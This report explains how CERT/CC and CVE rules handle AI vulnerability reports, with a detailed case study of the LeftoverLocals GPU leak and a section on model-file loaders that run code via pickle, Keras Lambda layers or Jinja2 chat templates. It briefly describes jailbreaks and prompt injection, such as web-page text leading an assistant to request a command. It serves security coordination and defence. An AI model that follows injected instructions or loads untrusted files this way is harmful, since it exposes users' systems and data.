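# Software Bugs and Model-Behaviour Flaws in AI Vulnerability Coordination

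## How coordinators triage a report, and the layers of an AI system

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means telling a product's vendor about a security flaw in private, and publishing the flaw only after the vendor has had time to fix it. The finder and the vendor often manage this themselves, but sometimes the vendor never answers, or the flaw affects many companies' products and the finder knows of only a few. A coordinator is a neutral party who then relays the report between the finder and the vendors and times its publication. One of the oldest is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors. Its work goes back to 1988, according to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). Many countries also have a national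 computer security incident response team (CSIRT), and some of these teams coordinate reports.

Some reports about AI systems concern ordinary bugs in the software and hardware that run a model, such as a server that accepts commands from anyone who connects to it. Others concern how the model responds to its input, as when a user phrases a request in a way that gets an answer the developer trained the model to refuse, even though the code worked as written. Coordinators built their procedures around the first kind. The web edition of CERT/CC's guide, revised since 2017, acknowledges that AI brings all the traditional software problems plus new ones in training data, training algorithms, models and their use.

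### From the report form to the vulnerability note

Finders report flaws to CERT/CC through a web form, preferably while logged into VINCE, the platform where finders, vendors and coordinators handle a case together. According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, the finder then receives an email with a tracking number, and the report stays "Pending" while the coordinators ask the finder any questions they have. Idaho National Laboratory, which handles disclosures in support of CISA, also works in VINCE. Its analysts open a case only after searching existing identifiers and old cases to check that the flaw is new, according to INL's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026).

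The coordinator then triages the report, deciding whether to decline it, track it or coordinate it. CERT/CC declines valid reports as well as bad ones. Its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, an undated and fairly old page, lists low severity and lack of staff time among the reasons.

If CERT/CC accepts a report, it tries to contact the vendor. By default it plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt, unless it negotiates another date with the finder. If the vendor does not respond, CERT/CC tries to warn the companies that build on the vendor's product, sends the vendor a reminder, and still publishes. If the vendor does respond, it joins a discussion in VINCE that all the parties can read. It can also file a statement about its own products, which CERT/CC reviews before adding it to the case.

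Someone also has to establish that the flaw is real. CERT/CC tries to verify a report while deciding whether to accept it, and may run its own tests later if the finder and vendor disagree about whether the flaw exists or how severe it is. INL first takes the claim to the vendor and brings in a laboratory if necessary. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes this step as mainly replication, in which the analyst repeats what the finder did and looks for the same result.

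A confirmed flaw normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID, a public identifier that lets people know they are discussing the same flaw. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign one. CERT/CC and many vendors are CNAs. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, apply to all of them. The CNA whose remit fits best, usually the vendor, has the right of first refusal. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, directs another CNA to assign the ID. The CVE record must name at least one affected product and give the type or cause of the flaw. CNAs normally choose the type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of kinds of mistake. CWE-770, for instance, covers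 software that allocates memory or other resources without any limit.

Severity is separate from type. It is usually measured with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker can exploit the flaw (over a network or only from the machine itself, with or without an account, with or without a victim's click) and how much the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to add its own score to each CVE record. It has since narrowed that work, and a commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *The NVD Course Correction* regards the CNA's score as the new default. This often leaves vendors scoring flaws in their own products.

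If all goes well, the case ends with a vulnerability note, a public advisory that CERT/CC numbers with the prefix VU#. CERT/CC typically shows the vendor and the finder a draft one to two weeks before publication. CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions* warns vendors that their status (affected or not) and statement will be published with the note. CERT/CC decides what appears on its site, but the finder still owns the information and can publish it at any time.

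### The triage decision

CERT/CC decides whether to accept or decline a report using Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). SSVC replaces a single severity score with a decision table suited to whoever has to act, so a coordinator's table differs from a vendor's or a hospital's. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* lists seven decision points for the coordinator.

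| Decision point | What the analyst judges | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Report public | Whether a usable account of the flaw is already in the open | yes, no |
| Supplier contacted | Whether the finder has made a good-faith effort to reach the supplier | yes, no |
| Report credibility | Whether the report is believable | credible, not credible |
| Supplier cardinality | How many suppliers are responsible for the component and its repair | one, multiple |
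| Supplier engagement | Whether the supplier answers and takes part | active, unresponsive |
| Utility | How useful the exploit is to an attacker | laborious, efficient, super effective |
| Public safety impact | Whether any more than negligible harm to safety could follow | minimal, significant |

Utility depends on whether an attacker can automate the attack and whether one success yields concentrated value (a server with everyone's data) or diffuse value (a single person's laptop). It is rated "super effective" if the attack can be automated and the value is concentrated, "efficient" if only one of these is true, and "laborious" if neither is.

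CERT/CC can decline, track or coordinate a report. Decline means it does nothing, though it may suggest that the finder contact the vendor. Track means it watches the case without taking overt action. Coordinate covers anything from technical analysis and notifying vendors to amplifying someone else's announcement.

At the first two decision points, CERT/CC declines a report that is already public, or whose finder hasn't yet tried to contact the supplier, unless the flaw affects multiple suppliers, is "super effective" and has significant safety impact. CERT/CC's *Report Credibility* advises analysts to start by presuming that a report is sound, because wasting a little work on a bad report does less harm than turning away a good one.

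The published table has 192 rows, one for each combination of values, and a count of them is instructive. 150 end in decline, 15 in track and 27 in coordinate. Sixteen of the 27 are the emergency combination just mentioned, which leads to coordination whatever the other four values are. The remaining eleven all describe a credible, private report whose supplier the finder has already contacted. Among reports of that description the supplier's engagement matters most. With an unresponsive supplier, eleven of twelve rows end in coordinate and the twelfth in track. With an active one, only two of twelve do, and both involve multiple suppliers and a super-effective exploit. (The table does not quite match the text around it. CERT/CC states that it declines reports that aren't credible, yet 18 rows marked not credible end in track or coordinate.)

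CERT/CC will therefore do no more than track a report that involves a single, responsive vendor, however severe the flaw. This includes reports of flaws confined to one AI company's own chatbot, if the company has a working security team.

A coordinator is more likely to take on a flaw that affects several companies. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give answers its safeguards should refuse, works on chatbots from several firms, and the finder has told the firms but published nothing. If the firms are answering and the analyst rates the exploit efficient, the outcome is decline when the safety impact is minimal and track when it is significant. If the firms are silent, the outcome is coordinate in both cases. When the firms are answering, the outcome can therefore depend on whether a chatbot's answer about, say, a poison counts as harm to public safety. The definitions separate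 "negligible" from everything above it, but they do not settle that question. The analyst also has to choose one value for engagement even when half the firms reply and half don't.

CERT/CC presents the table as an example close to its own practice and encourages other coordinators to adapt it. CISA has its own tree, with the outcomes Track, Track*, Attend and Act. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* bases these partly on whether attackers already exploit the flaw. The table and the tree both use the word "track", but CISA's outcomes concern how fast an organisation should repair a flaw, not whether a coordinator should take a case.

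Triage also limits what CERT/CC publishes. CERT/CC makes a second yes-or-no decision about publication at the end, but according to its *Publication Decision*, it expects to publish only on cases it has marked "coordinate". In its practice, one report becomes one case and one case becomes one publication, though analysts may split or merge reports on arrival. Splitting is useful when a single report contains several different flaws.

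### What counts as a vulnerability

This process starts only if the report describes a vulnerability. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as "conditions or behaviors" that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The first half of the definition in the current CNA rules is narrower, covering "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second half uses the same wording as CERT/CC.

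Neither wording mentions code or plainly excludes a model's behaviour. "Behaviors" is a broad word, and a security policy may be implicit, so a vendor need not have written down that its assistant should keep one customer's mail from another. The narrower wording requires a weakness in a product, and a model that a company sells or gives away is arguably a product. The CVE Program also forbids CNAs to decide an assignment on the type of technology alone, and its examples include artificial intelligence and machine learning.

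However, CNAs should not treat a behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. The rules' examples of impact include an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available, and other breaches of security policy. A model that obeys an instruction hidden in an email and forwards the inbox to a stranger clearly meets that test. Writing something offensive after a user coaxes the model may not meet it, because although the developer has certainly forbidden the output, the definitions leave unclear whether a ban on offensive text is a *security* policy.

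The rule on detection is a more specific obstacle. Safeguards on models are largely detectors, and none catches everything. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) did not count getting past a detector as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed to. The current version drops that example and excludes bypasses of "inherently imperfect" detection, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. A finder who could once point to a vendor's promise now has to argue that the safeguard hardly works at all, or find a defect in how the vendor built it. The first is hard to show for a safeguard that stops most attempts.

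Whether a flaw gets a CVE ID therefore depends a lot on who judges it. If a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. If a supplier with CNA status decides that an unpublished report describes no vulnerability, anyone who wants the ID has to go through a dispute procedure. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision after an honest effort should assign the ID anyway, so that people have a name for the issue they are disputing. For model behaviour, these rules can favour either assigning or refusing an ID, which helps explain why NVIDIA has been able to propose giving CVE IDs to software and not to models.

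### The layers of a deployed AI system

After accepting that a report describes a vulnerability, a coordinator still has to find who can fix it. This is hard with AI systems because a chatbot's answer depends on several layers of technology from different makers.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and driver | The processor that does the model's arithmetic, and the software through which programs use it | The chip maker, and on phones and laptops the device or operating-system maker as well | A new driver or firmware; the chip itself stays as sold |
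| Library | Shared code for loading models and doing the mathematics | Its maintainers | A new release, which everyone who built on the old one must then install |
| Inference server | Software that loads a trained model and answers requests with it | Its maintainers, and the operator who runs it | A new release, or tighter settings such as a login or a closed network port |
| Model weights | The numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds | The developer, and anyone with a copy if the weights are downloadable | Further training, or a different model; there is no faulty line to correct |
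| Application and tools | The product around the model: standing instructions, filters, and functions the model can call, such as searching mail or running a command | The application's developer, and the operator who grants permissions | New code, better filters, narrower permissions |

CERT/CC has had difficulty at several of these layers. Its *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* notes that GPUs and custom AI chips are unfamiliar to analysts trained on ordinary PC processors. Developers may include a model in a product as an opaque object, which neither code review nor most analysis tools can examine. Updates can also be difficult, because a system may depend on a specific version of a library or on a third-party model.

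It is often impossible to tell from the symptom alone which layer of an AI system is at fault. Suppose a user sees a stranger's private text in a chatbot's reply. The GPU driver may have failed to clear memory between two programs, which calls for a driver update. The inference server may have mixed up two users' requests, which calls for a server patch. Or the model may have memorised the text in training, which calls for retraining or a filter. Because the same symptom can need such different fixes, it makes sense to sort reports by the layer where the fix is needed.

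An infrastructure bug is a flaw in the hardware, drivers, libraries, servers or applications around a model that can be fixed by changing those parts, without changing the model's weights. LeftoverLocals, a GPU memory leak that exposed language-model output, is an example because retraining the model would not have fixed it.

A model-behaviour flaw is an unwanted response that comes from what the model learned rather than from faulty code. Most jailbreaks are flaws of this kind. An application developer can put a filter in front of the model to block some of the inputs that trigger the response, but inputs that get through can still trigger it. Only further training or a different model can remove the flaw, and further training may remove it only in part.

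In a mixed report, the attack exploits both a software bug and a model-behaviour flaw. It typically relies on prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. For example, text on a web page might lead an assistant to request a command, which the application might then run without checking it. The developer can add the missing check, and probably should do so first, but the model will still follow injected instructions on other web pages. Mixed reports don't fit well with the usual practice of giving each report one case and one publication, because the two flaws have different remedies and may have different owners.

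### What the routine process assumes

The procedure from form to note works well when a report meets four conditions. Reports of most infrastructure bugs meet them, but a report of a model-behaviour flaw can fail any of them.

1. There is an identifiable product and version. Library releases have numbers. A company can change a hosted chatbot overnight without telling its users. The CNA rules make some room for this, since a CVE record can identify a product by date and carries a special tag if the product exists only as a hosted service. They have less to offer when separately trained models from five companies show the same weakness. Products that share vulnerable code get one CVE ID between them, while those that share none should get different ones, and it is far from obvious which description suits five models that learned the same bad habit from similar data.

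2. Someone can repeat the test. A crash in a server usually happens again when the analyst sends the same file. Models commonly pick their words with some randomness, so a prompt that worked for the finder on Monday can fail for the analyst on Tuesday, and the vendor may have altered the model in between. As CERT/CC notes, an analyst can often watch only what goes into an AI system and what comes out. A failed replication then proves little, and so does a single success.

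3. There is a fix. The 45-day default, the testing of patches and the private warning to downstream companies all make sense because a repair is on its way. A CVE ID doesn't strictly need one, as CNAs should assign IDs whether or not a fix is available. But CERT/CC admits that in its conversations with the AI community it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean.

4. There is a vendor who can issue the fix. Even for ordinary software this fails more often than one might expect, and CERT/CC compares the reactions of companies new to disclosure to the stages of grief. AI adds cases in which no vendor fits at all. CERT/CC met one when it published VU#425163, a note on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that a classifier gets them wrong. The weakness affects every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model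 step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC wondered whom to contact. The researchers who devised the method could write another paper, which would repair nothing already in use. The developers who had built products on it were the right people, but CERT/CC had no list of them, and no easy way to tell from outside whether a given product contained such a classifier.

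## LeftoverLocals: a GPU memory leak that exposed language-model output

CERT/CC had struggled to work out whom to contact about adversarial examples. This was easier for LeftoverLocals because the flaw was in graphics processors (GPUs), which few companies design. Tyler Sorensen, of the security firm Trail of Bits and the University of California, Santa Cruz, found that GPUs from several makers kept one program's data where another user's program could read it. CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure and published it in January 2024 as VU#446598 (CVE-2023-4969). The finders used the flaw to recover a chatbot's answers, but the bug was in the infrastructure. The model behaved normally, and other software that used the GPU could leak data in the same way.

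### How the leak exposed a chatbot's answers

A GPU contains many compute units, each with its own small, fast memory called local memory. A program copies numbers it will use repeatedly into local memory, because fetching them from the GPU's main memory each time is slower. GPU programs are usually short. One may do a single matrix multiplication and stop, and the GPU then starts the next program in the queue, which may belong to another user.

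The affected GPUs did not reliably erase local memory between programs, even though programmers can't count on data there lasting from one program to the next. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, tested for this with two small programs. A "writer" filled local memory with a known number, and a "listener" read local memory without first putting anything there. If the listener found the number, the GPU was leaking. The listener needed only ordinary permission to run programs on the GPU.

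A language model computes its answer in layers, each largely a matrix multiplication whose numbers pass through local memory. In the demonstration, the victim chatted with a model of about seven billion weights (a "7B" model) on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, using llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. The attacker, another process on the same machine, could collect only some of the weights, but these were enough to identify the public model the victim was using, and the attacker could then download a full copy. The data entering the final layer was much smaller, about 4 KB, so all of it fitted into local memory. With that data and the downloaded weights, the attacker could redo the last calculation and read the answer as the model produced it.

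According to Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the card leaked about 5.5 MB per invocation (one run of a GPU program) and about 181 MB per query. The card has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, about 5.5 MB in total, so each invocation leaked all of local memory. A query therefore involved about 33 invocations. This matches one pass through the model, which has roughly 33 layers, each with a matrix multiplication. Language models make a separate pass for each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, so "per query" probably means per token here. If so, a long reply would leak far more than 181 MB.

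The demonstration had limits that matter for triage. Trail of Bits replaced one of llama.cpp's routines with a better-optimised one because the original did not leave the data in a convenient form, though it believes a more complicated attack would have worked without the change. The recovered text had repeated, missing and wrong words, including "Facebook" in place of a similar name. An attacker has to be running a program on the victim's machine at the same time. On phones, the researchers could rarely get two apps to use the GPU together, and attacks from web pages recovered nothing. They thought large cloud companies were unlikely to share GPUs in a vulnerable way, but could not confirm it. They did see the leak on Linux servers with several users, even between containers, which are supposed to keep programs apart.

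To fix the leak, the GPU must clear local memory in the same step as finishing a program, before the next one starts. Mesa, an open-source driver for AMD cards, already cleared local memory, but it used a separate program that waited in the queue like any other, so a listener could run just before it. Users could also rewrite their own GPU programs to write zeros to local memory at the end. This is hard because the code is often deep inside mathematical libraries, and a compiler may remove the zeroing because nothing reads the zeros.

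### From the report to the vulnerability note

Trail of Bits sent its report to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. CERT/CC acknowledged it three days later, began contacting vendors, and set a preliminary publication date of 11 December, which allowed about twice its usual 45 days. It assigned the CVE ID itself. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-4969*, a copy of the public record, lists 14 September as the date the ID was reserved. AMD acknowledged the disclosure that day, and Qualcomm did so the next day. NVIDIA replied on 29 September that its GPUs were not affected.

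On 22 September the case reached the Khronos Group, the industry consortium behind OpenCL and Vulkan, two standards that let programs use GPUs from different makers. Trail of Bits included Khronos because the leak appeared to break the Vulkan specification, which forbids implementations to violate any guarantee that an operating system makes about one process seeing another's memory. Khronos, whose members include the companies that write GPU drivers, put the finders in touch with representatives of the affected vendors and discussed specifications and tests with them. A standards body may not be able to fix shipped products, but it can provide the list of contacts that CERT/CC lacked for adversarial examples. Trail of Bits disclosed that Sorensen had been an invited member of Khronos since 2019, which may have made the introduction easier.

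The case later grew to include software companies such as Google and Microsoft. On 22 November Trail of Bits moved the publication date to 16 January 2024 because vendors had asked for more time. By its own count, it gave vendors 125 days in total.

Much of the useful information arrived in the last week. On 10 January the finders retested some Apple devices and found that a third-generation iPad Air no longer leaked, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still did. On 11 January they learned that Qualcomm had patched some devices and that Google would release mitigations in ChromeOS, which runs on its Chromebook laptops. Apple, which had not responded to repeated approaches through CERT/CC, replied on 13 January. On 14 January Google told the finders that some GPUs from Imagination Technologies also leaked. Trail of Bits had tested one Imagination device and seen only zeros. Imagination had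 given its customers a fix in December.

Trail of Bits and CERT/CC both published on 16 January, and CERT/CC revised its note the next day. CERT/CC warned that fixing the flaw would need cooperation among hardware makers, library authors, programmers, system integrators and standards bodies. It advised users to install whatever updates their vendors had released.

### What the vendors answered, and what they fixed

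CERT/CC also publishes the note as a machine-readable file, which companies can use to check automatically whether they own an affected product. The file lists five vendors as affected and six as not affected. The table shows these entries alongside the vendors' answers and the fixes they named.

| Vendor | Status in the file | Answer to CERT/CC or the finders | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Affected | Confirmed the flaw and published a bulletin | An optional mode, in driver updates from May 2024 |
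| Apple | Affected | Thanked the researchers and named newer chips with fixes | M3 and A17 chips; an A12 iPad also passed the retest |
| Imagination | Affected | Named a fixed release | Driver kit 23.3, December 2023 |
| Android Open Source Project | Affected | No statement in the file | None named |
| Red Hat | Affected | No statement in the file | Refers users to AMD's drivers |
| NVIDIA | Not affected | Its developers investigated and found no leak | None needed |
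| Arm | Not affected | The leftover data came from the same process | None needed |
| Microsoft | Not affected | The behaviour is "by design"; case closed | None |
| Intel | Not affected | No statement in the file | None |
| Adobe and Vivante Health | Not affected | No statement in the file | None |
| Google | None given | No statement in the file | ChromeOS mitigations for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs, January 2024 |
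| Qualcomm | Not listed | Confirmed a partial patch and promised more | Firmware for some devices, January 2024 |

Qualcomm's absence is the most serious defect in the file. CERT/CC names the company in the first sentence of the note as one of three whose GPUs leak, but software that checks only the vendor list would find no Qualcomm product to worry about. Google is on the list without a status, probably because the format allows only "affected" and "not affected" and CERT/CC had settled on neither. The note also refers readers to information from Google that the file does not contain. (The entry for Vivante Health may be a slip too, as Vivante is also the name of a company that designed GPUs.)

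The CVE record has a similar gap. OpenCVE lists products from AMD, Imagination and Khronos, but none from Apple or Qualcomm. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows that the Khronos entries are versions of the OpenCL and Vulkan standards. Someone patching from this list would look for an update to a specification and might overlook a phone with an affected Apple or Qualcomm GPU.

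Arm's answer shows how much a coordinator may depend on a vendor's own engineers. On three devices with Arm GPUs, the listener had found nonzero data, but not the number the writer had left there. The finders could not tell where it came from. Arm ran their code, concluded that the data was left over from earlier work by the same process, and stated that nothing had crossed between processes. Trail of Bits reported Arm's conclusion and listed the three devices separately from the ones that leaked. The evidence for Intel's status is weaker, because Trail of Bits heard nothing from Intel and relied on its own test, which found only zeros.

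AMD's fix took the longest. The company's bulletin, *GPU Memory Leaks*, describes a new operating mode that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. The mode is off unless an administrator turns it on, and AMD expects it to slow down machines on which several processes would have shared the GPU. AMD had said that mitigations would start in March 2024, according to SC Media's *AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Imagination GPUs could leak AI secrets via ‘LeftoverLocals’*, but the first drivers came in May. The Windows driver for the RX 7000 series, which includes the card used in the demonstration, followed on 5 June 2025, almost 17 months after publication. When AMD revised the bulletin in July 2025, it still gave October 2025 as the target for the older RX 5000 and 6000 cards on Windows.

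The companies that package AMD's software for Linux had to wait for AMD. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) lists the firmware package as vulnerable, with the fix deferred, in every release it covers as of July 2024. Red Hat opened a bug tracker entry, *CVE-2023-4969 hw* (2023), in December 2023, before the flaw was public, and the entry still had the status "NEW" in September 2025.

SC Media reported that Qualcomm's January patch covered the Adreno 630 family of GPUs, in phones with the Snapdragon 845 chip. But the two Qualcomm phones on which Trail of Bits had seen the leak used other chips, the Snapdragon 835 and the Snapdragon 8 Gen 2. Apple named no fix for the M2 in its statement in the CERT/CC note, which was last updated on 17 January 2024.

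### The severity score

CERT/CC did not score the flaw. The CVSS fields are empty in its *GPU kernel implementations susceptible to memory leak*, another machine-readable version of the note. Red Hat and the US National Vulnerability Database both scored it 6.5, and Red Hat's *CVE-2023-4969* shows that they chose the same value for every metric. In CVSS shorthand, the values are AV:L/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N for how easy the attack is and S:C/C:H/I:N/A:N for what it harms and how far the harm reaches. CVSS 3.1 assigns a fixed weight to each value except scope, which changes the formula and the weight for privileges.

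| Part of the vector | Meaning in this case | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AV:L (attack vector: local) | The attacker needs a program on the victim's machine | 0.55 |
| AC:L (complexity: low) | The attack needs no unusual conditions | 0.77 |
| PR:L (privileges: low) | An ordinary account is enough | 0.68 |
| UI:N (user interaction: none) | The victim does not have to click on anything | 0.85 |
| S:C (scope: changed) | The harm reaches beyond the vulnerable component | No weight of its own |
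| C:H (confidentiality: high) | The attacker can read sensitive data | 0.56 |
| I:N and A:N (integrity and availability: none) | The attacker alters nothing and stops nothing | 0 and 0 |

The first four weights give the exploitability, a measure of how easy the attack is:

8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 ≈ 2.012

The impact takes two steps. The formula first combines the three kinds of harm:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.56

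It then adjusts that number for a changed scope:

7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)^15 ≈ 3.993

For a changed scope, the base score is 1.08 times the sum of exploitability and impact, with a ceiling of 10:

1.08 × (3.993 + 2.012) ≈ 6.485

CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, which gives 6.5, in the "medium" band.

The judgement about scope adds a full point to the score. If an analyst decided that the GPU and the victim's data fell under the same security authority, the weight for low privileges would drop to 0.62, a simpler impact formula would apply, and the score would be 5.5. Neither score depends on how many vendors share the flaw, or on whether the leaked data is a medical question to a chatbot or part of a game's scenery.

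The weakness type attached to the record is doubtful. Aqua Security's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), a page that draws on the US database, lists it as a failure to release memory, which slowly uses up the available memory. Programmers call this a "memory leak", and the phrase is in the title of CERT/CC's note, but LeftoverLocals is a different problem. A failure to release memory makes programs crash, whereas the CVSS vector for LeftoverLocals records no effect on availability. CWE-226, which covers sensitive information that remains in a resource when someone else starts to use it, is a closer match. The familiar term led to a wrong label even though the finders had fully explained how the bug works.

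### Running the case through triage

CERT/CC does not use this scoring to decide whether to take a case. It uses the seven SSVC decision points, four of which are fairly easy to fill in for September 2023. The report was not public, and it involved multiple suppliers. It was credible, since the finders had working code and results from several makers' devices. The safety impact was probably minimal, because the flaw exposes data and controls nothing physical, although an analyst considering a hospital's use of such models might choose "significant".

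The SSVC values that now accompany the CVE record on OpenCVE include "no" for whether an attacker can automate the attack. That seems right, as the attacker must first get a program onto each victim's machine. This rules out a utility rating of "super effective". The rating is "laborious" if the typical target is one person's laptop and "efficient" if it is a shared server with many people's data.

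The other two decision points, whether the finder had contacted the suppliers and whether they were engaged, determine the outcome. CERT/CC's *Coordination Triage Decisions*, an older version of the SSVC documentation, contains the gating rules and outcomes for the possible combinations:

| Utility and safety impact | Finder has not contacted suppliers | Contacted, and suppliers active | Contacted, and suppliers unresponsive |
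|---|---|---|---|
| Laborious, minimal | Decline | Decline | Coordinate |
| Laborious, significant | Decline | Track | Coordinate |
| Efficient, minimal | Decline | Decline | Coordinate |
| Efficient, significant | Decline | Track | Coordinate |

CERT/CC coordinated the case. According to the published model, it should have done so only if Trail of Bits had already written to the vendors and they had not answered. Trail of Bits' published timeline begins with the report to CERT/CC and mentions vendors only after CERT/CC had begun contacting them. Unless Trail of Bits left out earlier contacts, the correct decision under the model was "decline", with a suggestion to try the vendors first.

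The analysts may have judged some value differently, or set the model aside, since it only approximates CERT/CC's practice. Either way, coordinating looks like the better decision. If CERT/CC had sent the finders away, they would have had to approach seven GPU makers by themselves, and at least Apple would probably have been slow to answer. They could then have returned some weeks later with a stronger case, because a supplier had not responded.

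The engagement value is also awkward here. AMD and Qualcomm answered within days of CERT/CC's outreach, which would make them "active", but the outreach was itself part of the coordination. An analyst who marks a supplier as active because it responds well to a coordinator will conclude that the case does not need one. Apple, however, was silent for four months, which suggests it was not active. When many vendors share a flaw, it would make more sense to record engagement separately for each and to coordinate if any important one is silent.

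### What held, and what "by design" meant

LeftoverLocals met most of the assumptions behind the disclosure process. Other people could repeat the test and get a clear result, because it checked whether a number planted by one program turned up in another. Arm used the finders' code to examine its own GPUs, and Google found the leak on Imagination devices that Trail of Bits had not tested. The finders could name the chip, the operating system and usually the driver version for each result. People also agreed on what a fix should do, although AMD released its fix late and switched off.

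Identifying the vendor was possible but harder than usual, because a flaw in one chip could require work from the chip maker, from Google for its Chromebooks and from each Linux distributor. CERT/CC gave all the affected GPUs one CVE ID, although they came from different companies and there is no sign that their drivers shared the faulty code. The current CNA rules would normally call for separate IDs, unless one blames the common standards, as the entries for OpenCL and Vulkan seem to do. The single ID let everyone refer to the same problem, but it made the record harder to keep accurate because no vendor was responsible for the whole list of affected products. A coordinator who wants one ID for a weakness shared by several companies' models could cite this case as a precedent, but would probably have the same trouble keeping the list accurate.

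Microsoft's answer raises a question that people usually associate with model behaviour, which is whether the reported behaviour is a flaw at all. Its three-sentence statement does not explain which behaviour it means. Microsoft did not write the GPU drivers, but Sorensen and Khlaaf observed the leak on a Windows 11 computer with an AMD card, where one program could read data that another had left behind. Windows was therefore involved in at least one of the failures. Arm, by contrast, denied that this happened on its GPUs. CERT/CC printed both statements and marked both companies "not affected", so a reader who saw only the status would think they had made the same claim.

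Microsoft's position may be easier to defend than it first appears. The Vulkan rule protects the guarantees that an operating system makes about memory. If Windows has never promised that one process's data in GPU local memory will stay hidden from another, a driver that exposes that data doesn't violate the rule. Trail of Bits disagreed, writing that several platforms clearly violated it. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability supports the finders' case because it covers implicit security policies, and most users would assume that a stranger's program can't read their chat. But a vendor can deny that it ever had such an implicit policy.

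The disagreement did little damage here. AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination all accepted that they had something to fix, so the leak got a CVE ID and a public note regardless of Microsoft's view. If Windows had been the only affected product, the finders would have had to dispute Microsoft's decision in order to get an ID, since Microsoft is itself a CNA, even though they had a working demonstration and nobody disagreed about what the code did.

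## Keras, SGLang and Ray: bugs in machine-learning libraries and servers

In the LeftoverLocals case, four chip makers accepted that they had something to fix, though some were slow. CERT/CC has had less success with the libraries and servers that load and run models. Between March and July 2026, it published five vulnerability notes on SGLang, an open-source inference server, but could not get the maintainers to take part in any of the cases. Two years earlier, Google had considered a danger in the Keras library not to be a vulnerability because it was already documented. Anyscale, which develops Ray, a framework for spreading AI work over many computers, took a similar position on a flaw that attackers later exploited.

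These are all infrastructure bugs, but attackers can exploit several of them through a model file, so a coordinator could easily mistake them for faults in the model.

### How a model file can run code

A published model consists of one or more files that hold its weights and some information about how to use them. Loading such a file copies the weights into memory, but in three common designs it can also run a program that came with them, which most people would not expect.

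Pickle is Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file holds data plus instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries out those instructions as it reads the file, as CERT/CC explains in its first SGLang note. An instruction can call any function, including one that runs operating-system commands, so whoever wrote the file can run commands on the computer that opens it. Checking the object afterwards doesn't help, because the commands have already run. Python's documentation warns programmers not to unpickle data they don't trust. Orca Security, the cloud security firm that reported the first SGLang flaws of 2026, thinks people still use pickle in machine learning because it is convenient. A programmer can save almost anything without first describing its structure.

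Keras is a Python library for building neural networks on top of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Developers can put their own Python functions in a component called a Lambda layer, and Keras saves those functions with the model. According to the security firm JFrog, the saved file stores each function as marshalled code (compiled Python turned into bytes), and an attacker can put a harmful function there.

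The third design involves chat templates. A language model reads a conversation as one string of text, so many model files include a template for joining the separate messages. Servers often process these templates with Jinja2, a small language for filling in text that can also evaluate expressions. Unless the server does this in a sandbox that blocks access to the rest of Python, an expression in the template can run commands.

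A file can do damage without containing any code. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, had a flaw that allowed this before version 0.17.1. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026), Ollama relied on the data size stated in a file. If that size was larger than the actual data, Ollama read on into neighbouring memory, which could contain API keys or other users' conversations.

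### Why the flaw belongs to the loader

The model's weights play no part in any of these attacks. A malicious file can contain an exact copy of a good model's weights, and training them further would leave the malicious content in place. Attackers also don't need to manipulate the model's behaviour, as they do with agent frameworks such as MS-Agent and CrewAI. CERT/CC writes of a "malicious model" when it describes the template attack, so a triage analyst might reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the model's developer should fix it.

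Changing the loader removes the problem. The Hacker News names two other programs, llama_cpp_python and vLLM, that had the same weakness in how they handled templates. Both projects fixed it in their own code, which made every malicious template in circulation harmless to people running the fixed versions. A hub such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can delete a bad file, and CERT/CC advises hubs to scan for unsafe ones, but an attacker can upload another copy the same day.

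One SGLang bug shows the loader's responsibility especially clearly. Libraries that fetch models commonly have a setting that lets them run code supplied with the model. According to releasealert.dev's *CVE History*, SGLang versions up to 0.5.9 could load part of a model with that setting off, get back a generic result, and silently try again with the setting on, running code the user had refused to allow.

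Lambda layers and pickle are harder to judge because they are designed to execute what is in the file. A vendor can fairly reply that the software behaved as documented.

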